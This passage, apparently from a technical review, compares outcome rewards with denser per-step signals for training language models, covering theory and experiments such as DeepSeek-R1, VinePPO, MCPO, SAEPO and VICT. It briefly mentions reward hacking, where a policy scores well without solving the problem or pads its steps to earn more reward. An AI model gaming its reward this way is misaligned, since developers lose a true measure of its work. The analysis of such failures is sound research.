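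The learner has a list of N directions in d-dimensional space, each a vector of length 1. One of them, v, is the correct one. The learner's first move is to pick a direction a from the list. The second state records that choice, and the second move has no effect. The inner product ⟨a, v⟩ measures how closely the guess aligns with the correct direction. It is 1 for the correct guess and at most 2/3 for any other. The average rewards are

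$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max(0,\langle a,v\rangle-\tfrac23)\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

| Alignment of the guess with v | First reward | Second reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 1 (correct guess) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

A better-aligned guess earns more reward in the first step but loses the same amount in the second, so every wrong guess earns a total of 2/3, however close it is. Only the correct guess earns more, because the last term of r<sub>1</sub> is zero for all the others.

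With per-step rewards, the second reward measures how close each guess was. It is a linear function of v, so the learner can combine the results of its guesses to work out v in about d²/ε² attempts. With outcome rewards, a wrong guess rules out only that direction, and the list can contain 1.5<sup>d/2</sup> directions, about 640 million for d = 100. The outcome is also a random pass or fail with the average shown in the table, so the learner has to repeat guesses. Chen and colleagues conclude that any algorithm needs at least e<sup>Ω(d)</sup> attempts, a number exponential in d, to come within 0.1 of the best policy.

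This is consistent with their algorithm's guarantee. For each of the N directions, some policy picks that direction with certainty, so C<sub>cov</sub> is at least N and the guarantee is exponential too. With per-step rewards, the learner can avoid the dependence on coverability by using the rewards' linear form, which outcome rewards hide.

The outcome reward in this task is as sparse as in the first section's example of a model that guesses one token out of a million. The per-step rewards add hints about where to look, which sum to zero over the attempt. Like the shaped reward for the bit-flipping task, these hints measure closeness to the target. A checker that scores only a language model's final answer provides no such hints, so the exponential advantage is available only if a developer can measure real progress during the response.

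A good starting model also removes the difficulty. If it picked the correct direction in a tenth of its attempts, about 1,300 attempts would include 130 correct guesses. The difference between 0.78 and 0.67 would then be three standard errors, for any value of d.

### How far back an outcome can reach

*The Critical Horizon*, a 2026 paper by Seyed Emadi, asks whether outcomes can reveal that a particular step was good or bad. It follows the meaning of a partial solution instead of its exact wording, and assumes that the meaning after one step fixes the probabilities of what follows. Consider two hypotheses about step t, such as that it is valid or that it contains an error. They imply different distributions, P and Q, over the state z that the solution is in after the step. The paper measures the difference with the χ² divergence,

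$$\Delta^2=\sum_z\frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{Q(z)}.$$

Later steps blur this difference, because a solution with an error may recover and a sound one may go wrong. If each later step preserves at most a share η of the divergence, at most η<sup>H−t</sup>Δ² remains at the outcome. The number of samples needed to tell two similar distributions apart is roughly one divided by their divergence. With n outcomes, a learner therefore cannot judge steps that are further from the end than

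$$H_{\mathrm{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

Emadi's example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. With η = 0.85, the critical horizon is 7.60/0.163, about 47 steps. The final test then can't be used to judge the earliest stages, so Emadi calls for at least one inspection along the way. With η = 0.90, the horizon is 72 steps. This doesn't prove that the final test is enough, although Emadi concludes that it is, because the theorem gives only a necessary condition and the evidence may fade faster than η allows. Extra data helps little, since at η = 0.85 ten times as many wafers would extend the horizon by only 14 steps.

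For example, suppose a solution follows a two-state chain in which it is either on track or off track and has a 3.9% chance of switching, in either direction, at each step. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.039)² = 0.85. A step that raises the chance of being on track from 50% to 72% has a Δ² of 0.2. After 47 more steps, its effect on the success rate has shrunk to half a percentage point, which is the standard error of a success rate measured over 10,000 attempts.

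In this chain, the steps that cannot be judged from outcomes barely affect the outcome. If a model improved every step before the horizon by the same amount, the success rate would rise by only about 6 percentage points, no matter how many such steps there were. *The Critical Horizon* uses fading evidence to explain why value networks trained on outcomes often predict nearly the same success rate for all early states. In a chain like this one, that prediction would be nearly correct.

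Suppose instead that a solution has a 10% chance of going wrong at each step and can never recover. Then η is 0.90 and the horizon is again 72 steps for the same n and Δ². But an attempt that is still on track with 72 steps to go succeeds only 0.05% of the time, so 10,000 such attempts yield about five successes. An early error ruins the attempt, but this doesn't show up in the outcomes because nearly all attempts fail anyway. The problem is again that success is rare, so the earlier remedies apply. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, η rises to 0.98 and the horizon to about 376 steps.

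The theorem limits only learners that compare outcomes. The paper's definition of outcome supervision lets the learner read every intermediate state, but its proof uses only the outcomes. Suppose a learner can recognise whether each partial solution in the first chain is on track. From 10,000 attempts of 200 steps, it could estimate the switching probability using two million moves, then work backwards to estimate the effect of a step 200 places before the end to within about 6% of its size. The outcomes alone reveal practically nothing about that step. A language model's training program has no list of such states, and recognising which texts have the same meaning is itself a hard problem.

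Emadi tested the formula on synthetic chains with known values of η. With 1,000 outcomes and η at 0.7 or 0.8, accuracy at judging a step fell to chance at or before the predicted horizon. The paper leaves estimating η and Δ² from data to future work, so the formula doesn't yet give a horizon for any particular language model.

For steps beyond the horizon, the paper proposes checkpoints, which replace the distance to the end with the distance to the next checkpoint. Even spacing is best when η is constant. The paper also warns against adding up step-correctness labels to form a reward. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps out of 100, but only 37% of its 100-step solutions contain no error. Of 50 language-model solutions to GSM8K problems, 16% scored at least 0.80 on the additive measure but ended in a wrong answer.

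### Does correlation limit the useful group size?

A developer might try to recover faint evidence by sampling more rollouts from the same starting point. *The Critical Horizon* argues that correlation limits what this can achieve. If the results of G rollouts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$G_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{G}{1+(G-1)\rho}$$

independent rollouts, which approaches 1/ρ as G grows. With ρ = 0.2, ten rollouts are worth 3.6 independent ones and 500 are worth 5. On GSM8K, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and the effective number levelled off at 2.2, close to the predicted 2.0. The paper concludes that methods such as GRPO face diminishing returns. If the limit applied to GRPO's baseline, groups of 64 would be hardly better than groups of four.

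The formula is correct, but it doesn't limit the baseline in this way. The theorem defines ρ as the correlation given the starting point. A model with fixed parameters samples its rollouts independently given the prompt, so this correlation is zero. The measured value probably reflects differences in difficulty between prompts. If a model solves half of the prompts 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time, two results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.35²/0.25 = 0.49 across all prompts, because one success suggests that the prompt is easy.

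That correlation matters when estimating the model's average accuracy. Extra rollouts on the same prompts soon stop helping, so the developer needs more prompts, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' rule for dividing a budget. But a group baseline estimates the success probability on one prompt, so its standard error keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/√G. At p = 0.25, the standard error is 0.31 with two rollouts and 0.054 with 64.

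Errors in a shared opening don't make rollouts dependent once the opening and the model are fixed, and neither does a model that writes nearly the same continuation every time, although the paper also attributes correlation to both. If every continuation fails because of an error in the opening, a low average is the correct estimate of that opening's value. Even with independent rollouts, doubling their number extends the critical horizon by only 6.6 steps at η = 0.90, so the paper's other point about group size still holds.

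### A claimed gap for learning a verifier

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Dongxin Guo, considers a learner that has to produce a verifier, a program that predicts whether a solution reaches the right answer. Each training example has n reasoning steps and comes with either a correctness label for every step or only the correct final answer (outcome supervision). The thesis claims that outcome supervision needs about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels do, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The claim requires "chain non-redundancy", meaning that different models can produce the same answers through different steps.

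The proof doesn't support this claim. In the theorem, the verifier's error with n steps and T examples is at most D·n·ln(T/n)/T under process supervision and at least D·n·ln(T)/T under outcome supervision, where D measures the complexity of the problem. The factor n cancels in the ratio of the two bounds, leaving ln(T)/ln(T/n). For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the outcome bound is about 1.5 times the process bound.

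The full proof in the appendix establishes even less. Its lower bound on the error under outcome supervision is proportional to n/T, and its upper bound under process supervision is proportional to n·ln(T)/T. Dividing them shows only that the error under outcome supervision is at least about 1/ln T times the error under process supervision, which would be true even if outcome supervision were somewhat better. When the proof converts these bounds into numbers of examples, the number for process supervision is larger by a logarithmic factor. The next line nonetheless gives a ratio of T/ln T in favour of process supervision, which doesn't follow from the previous lines and puts the number of examples, T, in place of the number of steps.

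The thesis also outlines an argument about n models that each make extra mistakes at a different step but have the same distribution of final answers. It concludes that a learner needs about n/ln n examples to tell two of the models apart. But no number of final answers can distinguish models whose answers have the same distribution. The learner would have to use the steps, and the outline doesn't include a calculation of how much information they provide.

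On MATH, the thesis reports that process supervision reached the same error as outcome supervision with 4.8 times fewer examples. The formula predicts 5.4 for the average solution length of 14.3 steps. This is evidence that step-correctness labels help train a verifier, but one average ratio cannot confirm the formula, since dividing the number of steps by three would fit even better. If each solution needs about 14 labels, process supervision used fewer examples but roughly three times as many judgements in total.

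### Finding the error and improving the policy

The table compares these results with the offline theorem and includes the case from Ren and Xie in which every step must succeed. The first four rows are about rewards, and the last two are about step-correctness.

| Result | What the learner wants | Source of the data | Assumption about coverage | Cost of outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A policy | Recorded attempts of a fixed policy | Small C<sub>sa</sub> | Polynomial factor in H over per-step rewards |
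| Ren and Xie, every step must succeed | A policy | Recorded attempts of a fixed policy | C<sub>sa</sub> at most 2, but the outcome is not a sum of step rewards | Can be exponential |
| Chen and colleagues, algorithm | A policy | The learner's own attempts | Small C<sub>cov</sub> | Guarantee worse by a factor of about H than with per-step rewards |
| Chen and colleagues, cancelling rewards | A policy | The learner's own attempts | None, and C<sub>cov</sub> is exponential in d | e<sup>Ω(d)</sup> attempts, against about d²/ε² with per-step rewards |
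| *The Critical Horizon* | A judgement of one step | Outcomes of independent attempts by a fixed policy | None, but each step preserves at most a share η of the evidence | Grows as (1/η)<sup>H−t</sup> |
| *The Deterministic Horizon* | A verifier | Labelled solutions | None, but different steps can lead to the same answers | Claimed factor of n/ln n over step-correctness labels, not proved |

None of these results contradicts the offline theorem. Even the claimed factor of n/ln n would be compatible with it, as the thesis points out, because the theorem allows polynomial factors. The exponential results for policies involve either poor coverage or an outcome that isn't a sum of step rewards. Which of these problems a task has can depend on how its state is defined. In the 20-choice task, the reward is given only if all 20 choices are right. If the state is just the step number, C<sub>sa</sub>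 is 2, but no sum of step rewards matches the outcome. If the state also records whether all choices so far were right, a single reward at the last step matches the outcome, but C<sub>sa</sub> becomes 2<sup>20</sup>.

*The Critical Horizon* argues that the offline theorem does not cover its setting because concentrability grows exponentially with length. Concentrability does grow this way when errors are fatal. If the data have a 90% chance of staying on track at each step, a perfect policy is on track after 72 steps about 2,000 times as often as the data. But in the chain where solutions recover, the data spend about half of their time in each state, so the ratio for states stays near 2 at any length. If the data also include the better actions, the offline theorem can guarantee a good policy there, even though outcomes alone cannot identify an early mistake.

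A learner can improve without identifying any single mistake because an update combines weak evidence about many steps. Suppose 100 steps each have a better and a worse option, and the true difference between the options at each step is 0.3 standard errors of its estimate. That difference is too small to identify the better option at any one step with confidence. Yet the estimates will favor the better option at about 62 of the 100 steps, so an update that follows them improves the policy on average, and later batches can improve it further. A developer who wants to repair one solution, or show a user where its reasoning fails, cannot average over steps this way and needs labels for which steps are correct or further attempts from points inside the solution.

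## Experiments that set outcome reward against denser signals

The theorems are consistent with a denser signal helping a great deal or hardly at all, so only experiments can show how much it helps a real language model. The results are hard to interpret because a denser signal usually comes with other changes, such as extra computation, longer answers or information that the outcome reward doesn't contain. Some denser signals raise the model's final score, while others only help it reach the same score sooner.

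### From choosing answers to training models

The best-known evidence for process supervision comes from choosing among finished solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions to a problem, and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. One reward model learned from final answers, and the other, a process reward model, learned from about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The solutions picked by the process reward model were correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, 72.9% of its picks were correct, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

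The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: by checking the final answer, by using a large process reward model to label the whole solution, and by using that model to label each step up to the first mistake. The step labels worked best at every amount of data. The large model's whole-solution labels also worked noticeably better than the final-answer check, although both methods give only one label per solution. Some of the advantage of process supervision over answer checking therefore came from more accurate labels, which mark solutions as wrong if they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

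A reward model that chooses among solutions has to tell good from bad, whereas a policy can improve without anyone locating its mistakes. Earlier evidence on training itself was less favourable to process supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school problems. According to Lightman and colleagues, it found similar final performance, although process supervision reduced the number of correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning. The 2022 paper also found that reward models trained only on outcomes approximated process-based feedback. According to the paper, the two kinds of feedback probably agree more closely in mathematics than in other fields, so the similar results may not carry over.

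*DeepSeekMath* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, once with a reward for each whole solution and once with a reward for each step. The step rewards gave better results on two benchmarks. Both kinds of reward came from learned models, however, so the experiment doesn't compare step rewards with a simple check of the answer.

The way *DeepSeekMath* used the step rewards could also let a model earn more by spreading the same argument over more steps. It normalised the rewards across the group and gave each token the sum of the normalised rewards from all later steps. If every step scores half a standard deviation above the mean, the first token gets +5 in a solution with 10 steps and +10 in one with 20. The labels used to train such reward models can also be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations in Lightman and colleagues'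 data are incorrect.

### DeepSeek-R1 and current practice

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the report on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which relied mainly on rule-based outcome rewards for reasoning tasks. The clearest test was R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The training used one reward for a correct result and another for the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, which shows that outcome rewards can produce a very large gain when the starting model already solves about one problem in six. The report didn't include a matching run with denser rewards, so it doesn't show which is better.

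DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using a process reward model. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic judgements are unreliable and human ones are expensive. Third, a process reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to score well without solving the problem, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation. DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues.

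Liu and colleagues, who proposed measuring the gap between the two most likely tokens, note in their 2026 paper that most open recipes have dropped the value network and use several responses to the same prompt as a baseline. Nearly all of these methods give every token in a response the same advantage. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes GRPO with rule-based outcome rewards and a length penalty for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, a language model grades the response against criteria written for that prompt. Olmo 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, also uses the group mean as its baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation.

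The popularity of outcome rewards is only weak evidence that they are the best choice, because they are also the easiest to produce. A developer can run a test suite millions of times without collecting labels for individual steps.

### Estimating the value of each step

Several groups found that better estimates of each step's value made learning faster. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) estimates the value of an intermediate point in a solution by having the model finish from there several times and taking the share of successes. This replaces PPO's value network but keeps the outcome reward. On mathematics problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less time. Time is the fairer measure because each VinePPO update requires many extra partial rollouts. These speedups are relative to PPO,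 whose value network is often inaccurate, not to a method that uses a group baseline.

Setlur and colleagues (2024) rewarded each step for progress, measured as the change in the chance that a separate "prover" policy would reach the right answer. They trained Gemma models on mathematics and reported five to six times better sample efficiency than with outcome rewards, and a gain of more than 6% in accuracy. Progress is an advantage, the kind of step reward that keeps the best policy unchanged. But before reinforcement learning could begin, they had to collect many rollouts from intermediate steps to train a model to predict progress, and a count of the samples used in reinforcement learning omits those rollouts.

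PRIME (2025) trains a second model on outcomes alone and derives a reward for each token from it, so it needs neither step labels nor extra rollouts. It updates this second model as the policy changes. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, PRIME needed about 40% as many steps as RLOO with outcome rewards to reach the same training reward, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Because PRIME learns its token rewards only from outcomes, this gain supports the view that standard methods leave some of the information in outcomes unused. Running and training the second model does require extra computation.

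These results are consistent with the mathematics of giving every token the same credit, in which irrelevant tokens add noise but no bias. Less noise should speed up learning, and faster learning produces a higher score when training stops after a fixed number of updates. The higher scores from denser signals therefore don't show that outcome rewards would have stayed behind with more training.

### When the model almost never succeeds

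In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) studied how the initial probability of success affects training. In their first task, a model had to produce a specific 14-word film quote. The model received the sparse reward only if its response contained the exact quote. The dense reward was higher when fewer insertions, deletions and substitutions were needed to turn the response into the quote.

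Before training, Qwen2-7B produced the quote in 3.5% of its attempts. With the sparse reward, it made no progress for about 40 steps, then rose to 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10% with the sparse reward, but nearly 50% with the dense reward. Qwen3-8B, trained with the sparse reward, did not produce the quote in 10,000 attempts, either before or after training.

Clay and colleagues call this reward dense, but it is still a single score for the whole response and doesn't identify which tokens were good. The improvement therefore came from giving different failures different scores, which let the model learn before its first success. This result is evidence that rare success was the obstacle, but it doesn't show whether giving every token the same credit is also a problem.

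The second task was a single AIME 2025 problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in about 4% of attempts. A language model judge gave partial credit for any of five intermediate results from the correct solution, with larger rewards for later ones. The table shows the share of correct answers in 128 attempts.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward | Partial credit |
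|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row shows the largest gain from a denser signal in any of these experiments. When the starting model already succeeded about a quarter of the time, partial credit made almost no difference.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Their results support this for starting success rates of 0.5% and 4%, but not for a rate near zero (the last row). In that case, partial credit raised the average reward to about 0.6, so the model learned some of the intermediate results, but it never reached the answer. This starting point was unusually hard because they had trained the model specifically to avoid the solution.

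The partial-credit learner also received much more information. Choosing the five intermediate results required knowing the solution, whereas the outcome reward required only the answer, 117. A developer who had the solution could instead keep the outcome reward and let the model start from part of the solution. The experiment doesn't show whether the model became better at solving other problems, because it was trained and tested on the same one.

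The film quote experiment also shows a drawback of partial credit. For models that Clay and colleagues had first fine-tuned on the quote, the dense reward led to fewer exact matches than the sparse one. A response with one wrong word gets nearly the full dense reward, so correcting that word adds little reward.

### Adding a judge's opinion of the reasoning

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, used a language model to compare solutions in pairs. They averaged all possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which avoids most of the ties that come from using only the grade the model would write. They combined the comparisons into a score for each solution and added it to the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

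When Qwen3-8B was trained on MATH with GRPO, adding a judge's score reduced the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy by about 10%, averaged over three runs. This figure doesn't include the compute used to run the judge.

The score can help when every answer in a group is wrong, because it still ranks the attempts. But it can help only so much on MATH, since models of this size soon solve most of the problems. The judge also makes mistakes. On a different task, operating a computer through text commands, it preferred the correct one of two attempts about 77% of the time. When every answer in a group is correct, the ranking favours whichever reasoning the judge prefers, even if that reasoning makes no difference to the result.

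The gain was larger in a robotics experiment, where the judge estimated progress at every step from images of each attempt. A robot policy learned to handle a ketchup bottle in a simulator with about 1.8 times fewer environment steps, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. Kwok and colleagues added the estimated progress itself to the reward at every step, rather than the change in progress. In principle, a policy can then earn reward by staying in a promising position, the same kind of double counting that can make a sum of Q-values misleading.

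### Moving credit between the tokens of a response

Another group of methods keeps the outcome reward and changes only how much of it each token receives. Liu and colleagues' method, MCPO, gives more credit to tokens where the two leading candidates were close. In a successful response, such a token can get four times the credit of one the model was sure about. In a failed response, it gets as little as a quarter of the penalty. For three tokens with gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 between the leading candidates, a response with an advantage of +1 would give them +0.43, +0.86 and +1.71, which still average +1.

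Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with MCPO by training MiniCPM5-2B-Base, a 2-billion-parameter model, for 200 updates on each of five selections of 2,048 problems. They tested each trained model on 297 competition problems. MCPO did better in all five comparisons, with an average accuracy of 35.95% against 29.4% for GRPO, a gain of 6.55 percentage points. It also did better in all three comparisons with Qwen3-4B-Base, by an average of 4.75 points.

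Longer answers could explain much of MCPO's gain over GRPO. The smaller model wrote an average of 1,208 tokens per answer after GRPO and 3,275 after MCPO. Across its ten runs, accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.87. MCPO's largest gains were over two GRPO runs with especially short answers, of 652 and 831 tokens. Without those two runs, the average gain is 5.2 points.

The two methods had the same number of updates but used different amounts of computation. If answer lengths differed as much during training as they did in the tests, MCPO generated about 2.7 times as many tokens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of credit from the effect of length. They also note that they didn't test random weights, so their results don't show that it matters which tokens get the credit. A GRPO baseline with equally long answers, or one trained for longer, might narrow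 the gap.

A denser signal doesn't always make answers longer. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) adds process supervision to GRPO and compares the two on four benchmarks. The average score rose from 41.0% to 43.6% in one comparison and from 51.2% to 52.3% in another, while answers became 11% and 14% shorter. Longer answers can't explain these gains, as they might explain MCPO's, but the gains are also smaller. In the first comparison, the score on one benchmark fell from 18.3% to 15.0%. S-GRPO, which the paper also classes as process supervision, scored below ordinary GRPO in both comparisons.

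### Comparing tokens by meaning

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for useful tokens. This is a separate network that translates a model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as volume or direction. A token gets extra credit if its features resemble those in correct responses to the same question more than those in incorrect ones.

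The experiments used three base models and two training algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | GRPO | GRPO with SAEPO | GSPO | GSPO with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6% | 38.7% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 50.2% |
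| OLMo-3-7B | 35.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

SAEPO did better in every comparison, and it also raised average programming scores. With the smallest model, accuracy also rose faster early in training. But the largest gain, 6.6 points for OLMo-3-7B with GRPO, is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. Replacing GRPO with GSPO, without changing how credit is divided among tokens, raised that model's accuracy by 6.4 points. SAEPO added only 1.4 points on top of GSPO.

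Zhao and colleagues also tested three earlier methods that give tokens different amounts of credit. KTAE identifies tokens that occur more often in correct responses than in incorrect ones, THR uses changes in token probabilities, and GTPO uses entropy. In six comparisons each, KTAE improved the mathematics average once, THR three times and GTPO never. GTPO lowered the average by 6 to 17 points. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they may not have found the best settings for the others. Still, the results suggest that uneven credit can easily be worse than equal credit.

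A possible reason is bias, which uniform credit avoids. A rule that consistently favours certain tokens can push the model in a direction the outcome reward does not support. In examples from *SAEPO*, the method penalised words such as "we" in a correct solution and rewarded "volume" and "pyramid" in an incorrect one. Words like "volume" and "pyramid" may be relevant to the question without improving the reasoning.

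There is some evidence that SAEPO's scores respond to errors in the reasoning, although they respond only weakly to repairs. Zhao and colleagues used a larger model to insert a mistake into 304 correct steps and to repair 120 incorrect ones. They then had the 1.7-billion-parameter model finish each solution 32 times from the original step and 32 times from the edited one. Inserting a mistake lowered the success rate from 74% to 17%, and repairing one raised it from 15% to 32%. On average, SAEPO's scores for the edited tokens fell by 0.58 standard deviations after a mistake was inserted and rose by 0.16 after a repair. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the sign of the scores during training, accuracy fell to 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

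Neither MCPO nor SAEPO can help when all the responses in a group have the same reward. MCPO multiplies the advantage, which is zero in that case, and SAEPO needs a contrast between correct and incorrect responses, which such a group lacks. Both methods divide credit within a response, but neither addresses the problem of rare success within any one group.

### Learning from a teacher's probability for every token

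On-policy distillation replaces the outcome reward with the opinion of another model. The student writes a response, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. The signal for the token y<sub>t</sub> is

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the signal is ln 10, or +2.3. If the student gave it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the signal is −4.6. Every token gets separate feedback in this way. Unlike ordinary distillation, this method trains the student on its own responses, including its mistakes.

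*On-Policy Distillation*, an article published by Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes the method and cites results from the Qwen team's Qwen3 report. The Qwen team compared two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger model's responses. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 55.0% before this further training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of GPU time. On-policy distillation, which provides a denser signal, raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 hours, about a tenth as long.

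The saving depends on having a stronger teacher, and the 1,800 hours don't include training one. The teacher's feedback also contains much more information about the problems than an answer checker's does, so the comparison changes both how often feedback arrives and how much information it contains.

Thinking Machines also trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in about seven to ten times fewer updates than reinforcement learning had taken. The teacher was no larger than the student, and all its gains came from reinforcement learning, so most of that training evidently went into finding the better policy.

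### Long tasks for agents

In *VICT*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested denser credit on agents that take many actions before they receive a reward. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent has up to 50 actions to complete a task such as finding an egg, heating it and putting it on the countertop. In WebShop, it has up to 15 actions to buy a product that matches a description. A program checks each result.

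Such a program usually tests several conditions but reports only the overall result. In WebShop, for example, it checks the product, the options and the price. VICT records each condition separately, looks for the action that fulfilled or violated it, and adds a limited correction to that action's group-relative advantage. If an agent picks up the right egg but puts it in the wrong place, picking it up can get a positive correction and the final placement a negative one. When VICT can't connect a condition to an action, it leaves the ordinary advantage unchanged.

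Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 updates with groups of eight and averaged the results over three runs. The table compares full VICT with simpler ways to use the same checks.

| Training signal | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Corrections assigned to random actions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Corrections only for final actions | 86.1% | 75.4% |
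| A direct reward for each condition | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| Full VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

The second row reports the kind of control that Liu and colleagues' experiment lacked. This control kept the number of corrected actions the same but assigned the corrections to the wrong actions. Nearly all of the gain disappeared, so it matters which actions get the credit.

The fourth row suggests that rewarding each condition gives about two thirds of VICT's gain. An average ALFWorld task has 5.8 conditions, so their separate results could carry up to about six bits per attempt, compared with one bit for success or failure. The program already had to evaluate the conditions to determine the outcome, and recovering their results took relatively little extra time. Adapting the checking programs took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work for each type of task, and training on ALFWorld and WebShop took 12–17% longer.

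VICT improved both the speed of learning and the final score. Average success in ALFWorld over all of training was 78.9% with VICT and 58.4% with GRPO. Both methods were run for 300 updates, so GRPO might have caught up with more training.

Other methods in the comparison improved on GRPO without using information from inside the checking program. GiGPO uses only outcomes to compare actions that different rollouts took in the same environment state. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised success from 77.6% to 90.8% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 72.8% in WebShop. Agents often return to the same room or web page, which allows many such comparisons, but in ordinary text two different openings almost never lead to the same state. SALT, which looks for shared and diverging steps across rollouts, was less consistent. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised success in WebShop to 76.2%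 but made almost no difference in ALFWorld, although it raised the smaller model's success there by 12 points.

Li and colleagues added a third test with Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines. VICT scored 56.6% on the retail tasks, compared with 39.1% for GRPO, and 45.1% on the airline tasks, compared with 36.0%. They treat these results as supporting evidence only, because the protocol differed from the main experiments.

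### How the gains vary with success rate and length

The next table orders the experiments for which Clay et al. and Li et al. report a success rate before training. For ALFWorld and WebShop, the first figure in each range is for a plain prompt, and the second is for a prompt that asks the model to reason before it acts. The second prompt is closer to how Li et al. trained their agents.

| Task and model | Before training | Length of the task | Outcome reward | Denser signal |
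|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film quote, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 14 words | 10% | nearly 50% |
| One AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | One written solution | 10% | 92% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4–13% | Up to 50 actions | 73% | 91% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5–11% | Up to 15 actions | 57% | 82% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 8–20% | Up to 15 actions | 66% | 84% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 15–31% | Up to 50 actions | 78% | 94% |

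The two largest gains from denser signals occurred where success was rarest. But outcome rewards can still work when the initial success rate is low. The smaller ALFWorld model's success rate started almost as low as that of the model in the AIME experiment, and training with outcome rewards raised it to 73%.

One likely explanation is that ALFWorld mixes easy and hard tasks. Before training, the smaller model succeeded on 0–2% of the tasks that involve two objects, and after ordinary GRPO it succeeded on 53.5%. It started at 6–17% on simpler tasks, such as moving one object, and what it learned there probably carried over. The model in the AIME experiment practised only one problem, so it had nothing easier to learn from. This supports the idea that a model trained with an outcome reward can learn hard tasks with the help of easier ones, although Li and colleagues didn't test this by training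 a model on the hard tasks alone.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gains depended on difficulty. They grouped the test problems by how often the GRPO-trained models solved them, using half of the answers to form the groups and the other half to measure accuracy. For the 2-billion-parameter model, MCPO gained about 12 points on problems that GRPO sometimes solved, but no more than three quarters of the time. It gained only 2.6 points on problems that GRPO never solved and 1.1 points on those it solved more than three quarters of the time. Dividing credit better requires some successful answers, and easy problems leave little room for improvement.

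These experiments do not establish whether denser signals help more on longer tasks, because none of them varied task length while keeping everything else the same. Token-weighting methods usually gained 1 to 7 points in mathematics, while VICT gained 16 to 25 points on ALFWorld and WebShop. This difference would be expected if undivided credit becomes a bigger problem as tasks get longer. But a 3,000-token mathematics solution may contain more tokens than a 15-action WebShop session. The agents' environments also have repeated states and separately checkable conditions, which make it easier to assign credit well.

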